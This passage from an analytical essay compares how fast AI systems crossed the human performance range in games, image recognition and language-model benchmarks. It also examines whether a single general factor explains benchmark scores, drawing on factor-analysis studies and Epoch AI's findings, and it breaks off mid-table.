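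The StarCraft dates are the weakest. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, has AI entering the range in 1998, the year the game came out, based on his impression from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional, by five games to none in StarCraft II, a later game in the series. AlphaStar could control its units faster and more accurately than any human, and many observers attributed its victory to this. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agrees with them. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that in 2019 AlphaStar played on the game's European servers and placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players. About 135 players could still have been at its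 level or above, so the twenty years from 1998 to 2018 are a lower bound for a complete crossing.

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and in the task a system has five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level by having five people try it. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The best system of 2010 scored 71.8%, and the neural network AlexNet passed the median in 2012 with 84.7%. The top human level is the 94.9% scored by one annotator, who had practised on a few hundred images. A system reached 95.5% in 2015. The annotator labelled 1,500 images, so the standard error of his score is about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the gap between his score and the system's.

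AI took three years to cross the human range on ImageNet and 49 in chess, but the range measured on ImageNet covers much less of human ability. Millions of people play chess and a few devote their lives to it, while hardly anyone trains to sort photographs into a thousand categories. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well a highly talented and trained human could do. If such a person scored 98%, AI would have taken longer to cross the range.

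ImageNet still fits the narrow-range picture best. Image classifiers performed below the level of an untrained person for at least 14 years, then took three years to go from that level to the trained annotator's. Chess programs spent almost no time below the human range, because the first complete program already played like a beginner.

### Attempts to reconcile the two pictures

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw an earlier version of Grace's data. In 2017 he considered several ways to reconcile the argument with the data.

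Alexander begins with Grace's explanation, harmful mutations, and accepts that they could explain why people differ so much. But it still seems to him that a mouse and an average person must differ far more than an average person and Einstein do.

His next idea is that people are bad at chess because the brain did not evolve for it. He compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that a girl's parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it does only a few operations per second, however fast the computer is. A weak chess player may be using his brain in a similarly roundabout way, and a master may have found more direct access to its power. On this theory the worst human players are close to the worst possible play, so the human range in chess covers nearly everything from zero up. The theory predicts a narrow range for tasks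 that brains evolved to do, such as seeing and moving. Alexander thought driving was a counterexample, since self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers. ImageNet, which he does not discuss, fits the prediction better, because human brains evolved to recognize objects.

Another possibility is that AI systems spend little time at human level in any single skill. A self-driving car may have superhuman reflexes but be hopeless on ice, so that its overall performance falls within the range of human drivers. This is close to the construct-specific account, with separate abilities adding up to one score. Alexander believes that this happens but finds it odd that the average lands inside the human range so often. One of his readers suggested that this is because people compare humans with machines only where both have a chance, and so nobody holds contests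 in compiling spreadsheets, for example. If so, the crossing times come from a biased sample, because it rarely includes tasks such as arithmetic, where machines crossed the human range very fast. AI Impacts acknowledges a similar problem with its own list, which is mostly board games.

Finally, Alexander considers whether the human range is enormous. On an imaginary "zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that improved at a steady pace would then spend most of its time inside the human range. As a rough check, he looks at the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference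 (5 against 2).

His figures show a problem for both sides. Comparing the lengths of two gaps requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured, and nobody has such a scale for the intelligence of mice, people and machines. The time AI takes to cross the human range avoids this problem because years are a real unit, but it depends on how fast engineers make progress as well as on how wide the range is.

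### Crossing times for language models

Language models take tests in dozens of subjects, and they have moved through the human range much faster than the game-playing programs, which each did one thing. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of humans to Ho and colleagues' capability scale as if they were models, placing each group by published human scores on the same benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 2.81 on this version of the scale.

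| Human group | Capability | Date at which AI's trend line crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (crowd workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert (PhD level) | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

AI systems thus went from average to expert level in 29 months. The distance from expert to top performer is the same, 1.99 units, so on a straight-line projection AI would cover it in another 29 months, for a total of just under five years. In chess, programs gaining 43 points a year would need about 32 years to go from the average player's rating, which AI Impacts puts at 1500, to the human record.

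So for language models the human range does look short when measured in years of progress, though far longer than Bostrom's few moments. It also looks evenly spread, with the best humans in this comparison as far above ordinary experts as those experts are above crowd workers. This is closer to Hofstadter's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

The positions of the human groups are uncertain, however, because most rest on two to four scores from studies with different time limits and incentives. The skilled generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, which is below chance, and 96.8% on GSM8K's grade-school problems. The top performers' position rests on two scores of 90%. A leading player got one on GeoBench, a geography test, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist got the other on the hardest problems in MATH. AI systems have since scored above 90% on MATH-500, though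 it also includes easier problems. The medallist's score alone would hardly place him far above the best systems, so the top performers' high position probably comes from GeoBench. One geography player's score is a weak basis for estimating when AI will pass the best humans in general.

FrontierMath provides better evidence about the upper part of the range. In a contest, teams of strong mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists had four and a half hours and internet access, and together they solved 35% of the problems they were given. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set of the corrected benchmark. The two sets of problems differed and the humans had little time, but the result makes it likely that AI surpassed a group of experts at mathematics with checkable answers well before October 2027.

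The argument assumes that progress will continue at this pace, and recent progress has if anything been faster than before. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures of capability at about the time in 2024 when reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The argument's conclusion is about human tests generally, so it depends on the pace holding for those tasks too.

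### Whether uneven crossing times count against one scale

Three years for images and 49 for chess may look like proof that AI has no single rate of progress. They are compatible with one, however. On the single-scale account,

crossing time = width of the human range ÷ growth in capability per year.

Suppose AI capability grows by 15 points a year. If beginners and champions at one task are 45 points apart, AI will take three years to cross that range. If the weakest and best humans at another task are only 5 points apart, it will take four months. The width of the human range can differ between tasks because of human factors, such as how many people practise the task and for how long. The growth rate can differ between decades, since chess programmers in 1960 had slow computers and the makers of language models have vast data centres. The rate can also change within a single task, as it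 did in Go, where AI improved slowly for decades and then very quickly.

The games are also poor evidence about a general scale because different programs played them. Rybka could not play draughts, so its chess rating is no evidence of any capability it might have shared with Chinook. Testing whether one scale fits requires systems that take many different tests and humans who take the same ones.

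The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's own method tests whether a single scale can rank both humans and machines, and the single scale fails. The lab had to leave out eight of its 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and the common-sense test HellaSwag, which are easy for people and were hard for AI. With those eight included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Missing data partly explains this, since crowd workers had mostly taken the common-sense tests and experts the scientific ones. When the lab filled the gaps by assuming that experts would get full marks wherever ordinary people scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average human, but the average human still seemed to rank too high. As the lab says, the crossing dates therefore apply to technical and scientific tests.

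Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think that no amount of data would help. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. To turn it into one number, someone has to list the kinds of task and decide how much each one counts, and they see no way to do this that isn't arbitrary. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give it a very different score. They expect AI to remain "strange", superhuman at some tasks but prone at others to errors that few humans would make.

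Their objection is strong against the claim that an AI system has reached human level overall, because that depends on how much weight each test gets. It is weaker against the prediction that AI will top human tests generally, because a system that beat the best humans on every test would come out ahead under any set of weights. But without a common scale, the date when AI tops every test depends on the ability that improves most slowly.

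### The OECD's forecast for 2026

In 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked computer scientists which questions AI could answer on its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), a test of everyday reading and arithmetic given to adults in many countries. It repeated the exercise in 2021. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) concludes that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy. It adds that the experts expected AI to solve both tests entirely by 2026.

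The OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* describes how 11 computer scientists rated AI's ability to answer each question on the test, from 0% (no) to 100% (yes). No AI system took the test. The experts were asked to assume that a team had up to a year and a million dollars to adapt existing technology to it. Because they disagreed sharply about numeracy, the OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning for that part. In the main analysis, a question counted as solvable if most of the experts with a definite opinion said yes.

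| Difficulty of question | Average adult, literacy | AI, literacy | AI, numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 90% | 100% | 67% |
| Level 2 | 68% | 93% | 75% |
| Level 3 | 43% | about 70% | 63% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | about 70% | 40% |

The adult column shows the share of questions that an average adult would answer correctly. The AI columns show the share that a majority of experts thought AI could answer, so a vote of six to five counts as much as a unanimous one. This makes little difference in literacy, because at least two-thirds of the experts agreed on 48 of the 57 questions. In numeracy, they reached that level of agreement on only 18 of 56. Five of the 15 numeracy experts gave AI average ratings of 20% or less, while four gave it 80% or more.

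Much of the disagreement arose because the optimists and pessimists pictured different systems. One question shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks for her travel expenses. The optimists pictured a system trained on similar tables. The pessimists pictured one system that could handle this question along with every map, chart and diagram in the rest of the test, and they doubted that anyone could build it within the budget.

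The wide range for numeracy, 57–88%, has another source. The experts judged that AI would do worse on the easiest questions than on Level 2 questions, which is not how human test-takers perform. AI resembled an adult at Level 2 on easier questions and an adult at Level 3 on harder ones. The two ends of the range presumably correspond to those two levels, so the difference of 31 percentage points in AI's rank among humans arose from trying to place it on a scale built for people.

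The four specialists gave their ratings in 2022, after a year of rapid progress in mathematical reasoning. Three thought AI was close to solving the numeracy test, and the fourth, who had given the lowest ratings, agreed that AI would probably solve it within a year.

Results on other tests since then support the forecast. The best systems now score close to full marks on GPQA Diamond and on MATH-500, whose competition problems demand far more mathematics than a mileage log. They would very likely outperform nearly all adults on PIAAC. In literacy, the 2021 estimate of AI performance was already high enough to do so. This evidence is indirect, though, because these tests are mostly text, while the OECD's experts worried about charts, maps and questions that require clicking on an answer or highlighting a passage.

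Answering every question on a test correctly is also harder than outscoring nearly everyone who takes it. PIAAC's two parts have 113 questions, so a system with a 99% chance of getting each one right would have only about a one in three chance of a perfect score (0.99^113 ≈ 0.32). The OECD's experts were probably right that AI would reach the top of the human range on PIAAC by 2026, but only running the complete test in its original formats could show whether they were right about every question.

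### What a top score marks

The premise that a top score marks the top of human ability fails for PIAAC's literacy and numeracy questions. PIAAC has to sort ordinary adults, so only 12 of the literacy questions and six of the numeracy questions are at Level 4 or above, and a professional mathematician would find all of it easy. This makes the prediction about test scores easier to fulfil, because AI can get a top score long before it matches the best humans at the underlying skill.

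The premise fails in the opposite direction in chess, which has no top score. Programs passed the human record and kept improving. Draughts has a limit, because a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The program Chinook had already reached the level of the best human player in 1994.

An AI system may match professionals on a test of their work without being able to do their jobs. OpenAI built GDPval with the help of hundreds of experts, using realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry professionals on GDPval shortly after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI's explanation is that the benchmark does not fully reflect the work, though companies may instead have been slow to adopt the technology.

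## One general factor in benchmark scores

Across thousands of language models and tests in many subjects, models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The general factor is the single statistical dimension that best summarises these correlated scores. Studies of benchmark scores repeatedly find a large general factor. Researchers disagree about what causes it, and the cause affects whether it will persist in future systems.

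### From correlations to a factor

A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In an invented example, many language models take a set of word problems, a geography quiz and the Hundred Sums, and every pair of tests correlates positively. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold.

| | Correlation with Hundred Sums | Correlation with word problems | Correlation with geography quiz | Weight in first component | Loading on factor |
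|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred Sums | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Word problems | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| Geography quiz | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.7 |

The last two columns come from two different methods. In principal component analysis, researchers find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from system to system. They first rescale each test to a variance of 1, so three tests have a total variance of 3. They also require the squared weights to add up to 1, since larger weights would otherwise increase the sum's variance. The best weights here are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, which give a sum with a variance of 2.28. This sum, the first principal component, captures 76% of the total variance. That percentage means little without the number of tests, because the first component would capture 33% of the variance in three unrelated tests and about 3% in thirty.

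Factor analysis begins with a formula for how the scores arise:

score on test i = λᵢf + eᵢ.

Here f is the system's standing on a factor common to all the tests, the loading λᵢ is how strongly test i depends on that factor, and eᵢ covers everything specific to test i, including luck. If the eᵢ terms are uncorrelated across tests, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The loading of the Hundred Sums is then √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other tests. The factor accounts for a share of each test's variance equal to the square of that test's loading, and the three shares average 65%.

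The same scores give 76% by one method and 65% by the other. Kearns says the results differ because principal component analysis is in effect a factor model without the error term, so its components also absorb some of what is specific to each test.

With more than three tests, a single factor rarely reproduces every correlation. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis. They generate random scores for the same number of systems and tests, and keep only the factors that explain more variance than the corresponding factors in the random data.

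Neither method identifies what causes the correlations. Exactly the correlations in the table could arise even if the three abilities were causally unrelated and developers had to pay for each separately, because richer developers might spend more on all three. The loading of 0.9 would still describe the scores correctly, but improving a system's arithmetic would not improve its geography.

### How much one factor captures

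*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) was an early large study. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share their models. Many were near-copies of one another, so they removed duplicates, partly by looking for models of the same size with almost the same name, and kept 591. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave much the same results.

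Ilić and Gignac chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, but the scores did not separate into the four abilities. When Ilić and Gignac fitted a model with all four under one general ability, two of the estimated variances were negative, which is impossible for a true variance. They settled on a model with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the 40–50% that is typical of human intelligence tests.

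The tests were less varied than they sound, since nine of the 12 consisted of questions from MMLU and none involved spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac concede that this may have inflated the factor, but they point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Their tests were also long, with a median of 300 questions, and chance affects scores less on long tests, which raises the correlations between them. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

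Subject matter poorly predicted which scores correlated. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, both from MMLU, while European history and ethics correlated at 0.94. The mathematics sets had only 51 and 41 questions, so chance affected their scores, but correcting for this with the reliabilities that Ilić and Gignac report raises the correlation only to about 0.44.

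Later studies with other samples mostly found the factor at least as large:

- Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 base models, which are models before any training to follow instructions. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share of one factor at almost 70%, with up to three components larger than chance would produce.
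- *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a recent set of leading systems, and only one component larger than chance.

The share was 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models, and 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which used only five benchmarks for this calculation.

In a more varied set of tests, the first component captured less of the variance, about half. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks from 2023 or later and systems with at least eight scores. The benchmarks include tests of operating a computer, answering questions about videos and playing games. All the component's weights were positive. They were fairly even among the benchmarks that contributed most, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems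 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

Half is still far more than unrelated tests would give, but many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five nearest neighbours. These estimates follow the pattern already in the data, so they may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

### Why the range of systems matters

A correlation also depends on how different the systems are. If a shared ability contributes a variance of G to each of two tests, and everything else contributes S, the correlation between the tests is

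r = G / (G + S).

In a sample that runs from weak old systems to strong new ones, G might be 4 and S might be 1, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among systems released within the same few months, the shared ability varies much less. If G falls to 1 and S stays at 1, the correlation drops to 0.5, although the tests have not changed.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which helps explain why correlations are high even on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, where the ranking of current models differs from their general ranking. In a related analysis, Epoch AI says that general capability also correlates strongly with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system.

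The comparison with human intelligence is less striking than it looks because Ilić and Gignac's sample was so varied, running from very small models to ones with tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). A human sample that ran from toddlers to professors would also show much higher correlations than the usual 0.45 to 0.50. A factor that explains most of the difference between old and new systems may also explain little of the difference between the five best, which is what matters when a benchmark saturates.

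### Individual questions

Most of these studies used total scores. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) instead analyzed individual answers from over 4,000 models on six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which questions depend on which factors, then check how well the correlations this predicts match the observed ones. Fitting all of the roughly 88 million answers at once was impractical, so they repeated the analysis on 400 random selections of questions.

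They compared six structures. As a control, they shuffled the questions at random among the six benchmarks and fitted the structures again. The table gives the comparative fit index for five of the structures. An index of 0 means a structure does no better than assuming no correlations, and 1 means a perfect match.

| Structure | Real benchmarks | Shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.34 | 0.11 |
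| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Six abilities that may correlate | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| General factor plus one specific factor per benchmark | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The same, with specific factors that may correlate | 0.89 | 0.87 |

A structure with six unrelated abilities fits by far the worst, which is strong evidence against the purest version of the construct-specific account. Hardy and colleagues prefer a bifactor model, which has a general factor and one specific factor per benchmark. It fits better than one general factor alone, but nearly half of that advantage remains when the questions are shuffled. Much of the gain must therefore come from the model's extra flexibility, not from anything the questions on a benchmark have in common.

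The specific factors still helped predict held-out answers. The bifactor model and a model with six unrelated abilities both predicted them very well, while the general factor alone did somewhat worse. A system's other answers on GPQA naturally help predict its next one, whether or not GPQA has anything to do with mathematics.

None of the structures fully explained the correlations between questions. Factor models and item response models both assume that once a system's abilities are known, its success on one question gives no further information about its success on another. Hardy and colleagues found many pairs of questions that violated this assumption. For example, if two questions require answers in the same unusual format, a system that cannot produce that format will fail both, however much it knows.

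When questions depend on one another in this way, a test contains less information than its length suggests. Akhtar and colleagues make a similar assumption in their saturation index, which uses the square root of the number of questions as the effective number, though Hardy and colleagues' result does not show that this is the right reduction. Shared quirks can also inflate the general factor. If a model has trouble with the format of all six benchmarks, it will seem to lack general ability. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they do so for language models.

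Ranking models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average score changes the top of the ranking most. When Hardy and colleagues did this, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did.

### Model size as a confounder

Model size could be a confounder that makes scores on different benchmarks rise together, just as children's shoe size and vocabulary both grow with age. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general factor score. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. It raised the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.52, and changed the other five specific factors by no more than 0.13 in either direction.

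Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when it was compiled. The set includes detecting sarcasm and naming the shape that a piece of code draws. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each task's scores from model size, and correlated the remaining differences between actual and predicted scores. Controlling for size in this way lowered the average correlation by a quarter, to 0.48.

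Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it ignores the amount and quality of the training data. Controlling for a better measure might remove more of the correlation between scores. But if larger networks do better at everything because they have more general capability, controlling for size removes too much, including some of the effect of that capability. The shoe example doesn't have this problem, because age doesn't improve vocabulary by increasing shoe size.

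#### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, changes the factor formula in two ways. The usual formula for several factors is

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a system's scores, f is the list of its capabilities, L is the table of loadings and e is the list of errors. Kearns lets size influence the capabilities directly:

f = w log n + ε.

Here n is the number of parameters, w gives the effect of size on each capability, and ε is the part of each capability that size does not explain. His other change is to replace each score x with a rescaled version of

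log((x − c) / (1 − x)),

where c is the score that guessing would earn. This straightens out the S-shaped curve of the item response model, so that the rest of the formula can be linear. Scores transformed like this are called log-odds.

| Version, with five factors | Misfit (RMSEA, lower is better) | Largest factors' shares of the common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
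| Log-odds, without size | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log-odds, with size | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

One factor dominates in the standard version, but in Kearns's version the variance is spread over three factors. He links them to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and common sense, and to keeping track of many steps. He concludes that including size shows the dominant factor is illusory.

His results do not support that explanation. The dominant factor splits when the scores are converted to log-odds, before size enters the formula, and adding size hardly changes the shares. The effect of log-odds may also be specific to his data, since in *One Capability or Many?* the same kind of transformation made the first component larger. Finding three factors does not rule out a general one, because Kearns's formula allows the factors to correlate, and if they rise and fall together, they could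 have a single source.

The evidence on fit is also mixed. Adding size makes the misfit slightly worse but improves the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). Size therefore contains information about the scores, but this does not show that the general factor is only size.

#### Predicting unseen tasks

Kearns also tested how well the rival methods predict scores on a withheld task. He withheld one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to learn how scores depend on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. This resembles real forecasting, where people have to extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger ones.

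Kearns's structured capabilities model had an average squared error of 1.16, measured in log-odds, compared with 1.47 for a method based on Ruan and colleagues' principal components and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. It did better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, Temporal sequences. Kearns's factors also came from log-odds and the principal components from raw scores, so even a clear advantage would not have shown that including size improved the predictions.

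The poor result for size alone is more informative. If the first principal component were only a proxy for the number of parameters, it could hardly predict better than that number does. But the five principal components cut the error by more than half, and in the example Kearns examines closely, only the first was closely related to the withheld task. Size is one reason scores rise together, but the general factor reflects much more than size.

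### A component that separates Claude from other models

Epoch AI found a second component in the variation left after the general one, but it was barely larger than chance would produce. Its largest positive weights were on tests in which a system carries out tasks by itself, such as doing office work in a simulated company or operating a computer. Its largest negative weights were on a visual physics test, the hardest FrontierMath problems and questions about videos.

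The analyst who found this component first described it as being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognised this as a description of Anthropic's Claude, and Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five systems that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component could equally be called a contrast between the two companies' models.

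Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares a model's scores in each field with its general score. This pattern barely exceeds chance, but it has lasted. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, did better at software engineering than their general level would suggest. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level.

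Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". Under the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the system better at everything. Under the contingent explanation, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores rise together because customers want systems that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

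Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they soon beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming and agentic work did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one kind of training improved everything. But developers might spend this money even if the training did carry over to other tasks.

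### What would tell the two explanations apart

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no system has trained on it, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. They should in the deep world, but not in the contingent world, because no developer has invested in that ability. However, outsiders do not know what the systems saw in training, so they cannot tell what is unusual for them. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tests.

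A training experiment would be more direct. A developer could train copies of one model on a single skill each, then test every copy on all the skills. If training in programming improved geography and law about as much as training in those subjects did, the deep explanation would be hard to deny. If each copy improved only at its own skill, the contingent explanation would be the better one.

Existing data come close to this in two cases, which support different conclusions. Ruan and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. The developer of a family uses much the same data and methods for every member, so the larger models get no extra training in particular subjects. Increasing compute still improved scores across the board. The first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and a straight line explained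 more than 90% of the variation within a family.

This fits the deep explanation, but the contingent one could also account for it. The training data contain mathematics, history, code and much else, so a larger model may simply learn more of each. Improvement would then be broad because the data are broad, and an ability that the data did not cover would not improve.

Later training seems to work differently. Hardy and colleagues compared models with and without a chat template, a format associated with training to follow instructions. Models with the template were an estimated 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. They were 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, and 0.22 lower on the general factor. This looks like the contingent world, where developers improve the ability they work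 on and may lose another. But the comparison is observational, so the two groups of models may differ in other ways.

Both explanations may therefore be partly right. Initial training on broad data may raise most abilities at once, while later training raises particular ones. If so, the size of the general factor will depend on how developers divide their effort between the two stages.

### The case for the factor as a predictor

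A general factor that predicts scores on tests a system has not taken would save the cost of running those tests, even if nobody knows what causes the factor. Similarly, doctors could use a child's height to estimate shoe size without a theory of growth.

A model's scores on some benchmarks can often be used to predict its scores on others accurately. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to learn how simple benchmark scores relate to performance on agentic tasks, and correctly predicted how well the much stronger GPT-4 would do. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a larger test, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Public sources gave scores for only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. The researchers hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

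These results support a small number of dimensions rather than one. Predictions in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* were best with two dimensions, and two factors explained more than 90% of the variance in the largest groups of models and benchmarks with no missing scores. Ruan and colleagues found that programming ability, which their third component mainly reflects, was especially important for predicting agentic performance, so a single general score would have left out useful information.

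A prediction with an error of 4.6 points is easily good enough to tell a system that will score 40% from one that will score 80%. But it could not rank the top five systems on Vals AI's list for GPQA Diamond, because their scores are within about 1.5 points of one another. When a benchmark is close to saturation, the general factor can indicate that the leading systems will all do well, but not which of them is best.

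The cause also matters when people use the factor to forecast. In the deep world, a system with a higher general score should do better even on tests that no developer has thought of. In the contingent world, the correlations last only as long as developers keep investing in every ability. Epoch AI expects that they could do so for some time, because they have the money and their methods work for many kinds of task. But if a developer stopped investing in mathematics and put everything into programming, a formula fitted to past systems would overestimate the next system's mathematical ability from its programming scores, and forecasters could not detect the error from the formula alone.

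## Evidence for several separate abilities

Many unrelated abilities can together produce a large general factor. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* traces this point to work by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in 1916. If there are 1,000 unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 700 of them, any two tests will share about 490. If all the abilities count equally, the tests' scores will correlate at 490/700, or 0.7. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among real tests, and a correlation of that size can arise without any general ability.

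The construct-specific account therefore needs other evidence, such as clusters of scores that one factor cannot explain, or a change to a system that raises some abilities while others stay the same or fall.

### Three factors in early language models

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks. Most of the models predated ChatGPT. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text).

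Eight of the 29 models had been trained to follow users' instructions, which is called instruction tuning. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language modelling factor. This makes sense because tuning shifts a model from imitating ordinary text towards answering questions. The construct-specific account predicts this sort of result, though the tuned and untuned models also differed in other ways.

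Ilić and Gignac found one general factor a year later. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who favour measuring abilities from a fixed list, attributes such disagreements to the choice of models and tests. If nearly all the models in a sample have an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability explains none of the differences between them and no factor appears for it. The choice of tests also matters. Ilić and Gignac had no test of raw text prediction, so they could not have found a factor for it.

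There are also reasons to doubt the three factors. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, although a second method better suited to small samples gave much the same grouping. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two models. Two versions of InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next model scored 1.04 and most scored below zero. In the published scores, those two models account for about 78% of the variance in reasoning. The factor may mostly reflect how far ahead OpenAI's two best models were on a particular group of tasks.

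Finding three factors also does not rule out a general one. The factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. The formula used earlier for three tests gives a general factor with loadings of about 1.0 on comprehension, 0.5 on reasoning and 0.4 on language modelling. These loadings are very uncertain because they are based on only 29 models, but they show that the same data can be described by three abilities or by one general factor.

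### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half the possible scores were missing, so he compared changes over time using only the 22 models with results on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. He divided these models into four eras and ran a principal component analysis on each.

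| Era | Models | Average correlation between tests | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
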